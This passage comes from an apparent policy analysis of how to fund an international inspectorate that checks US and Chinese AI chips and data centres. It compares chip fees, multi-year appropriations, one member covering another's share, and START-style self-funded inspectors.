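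**Automatic fees**, such as a charge on each AI chip, protect the budget only if a government that withholds its dues cannot also interrupt the fees. In the table's scenario, fees provide $200 million, already available in January, and each main member's dues fall to $90 million. If American and Chinese customs officers collected the fees, either government could keep the money its officers collected. Direct payments from chip manufacturers would be safer, particularly if the manufacturers were in third countries, but China could still forbid its own manufacturers to pay.

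Multi-year commitments would reduce the yearly argument over the budget and could build in increases for inflation, but they would not provide any cash if a government broke its promise. Congress can provide money that stays available for several years, as it does for American embassy buildings. That money is less secure than money already in the inspectorate's account, because a later Congress can cancel what remains. In its 2027 request, the administration asked to cancel about $2.3 billion of earlier foreign affairs funding.

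The other main member could also cover the gap. But if the United States stopped paying and China paid both shares, China would provide 90% of the inspectorate's income while the inspectorate was judging American compliance, and few people in Washington would trust the results. Even if China paid only its own share, it would provide 82% of the remaining income.

START's method, in which each government pays its own inspectors, avoids this danger. If China stopped funding its inspectors, they would have to leave American data centres, but the United States would still pay its own inspectors in China.
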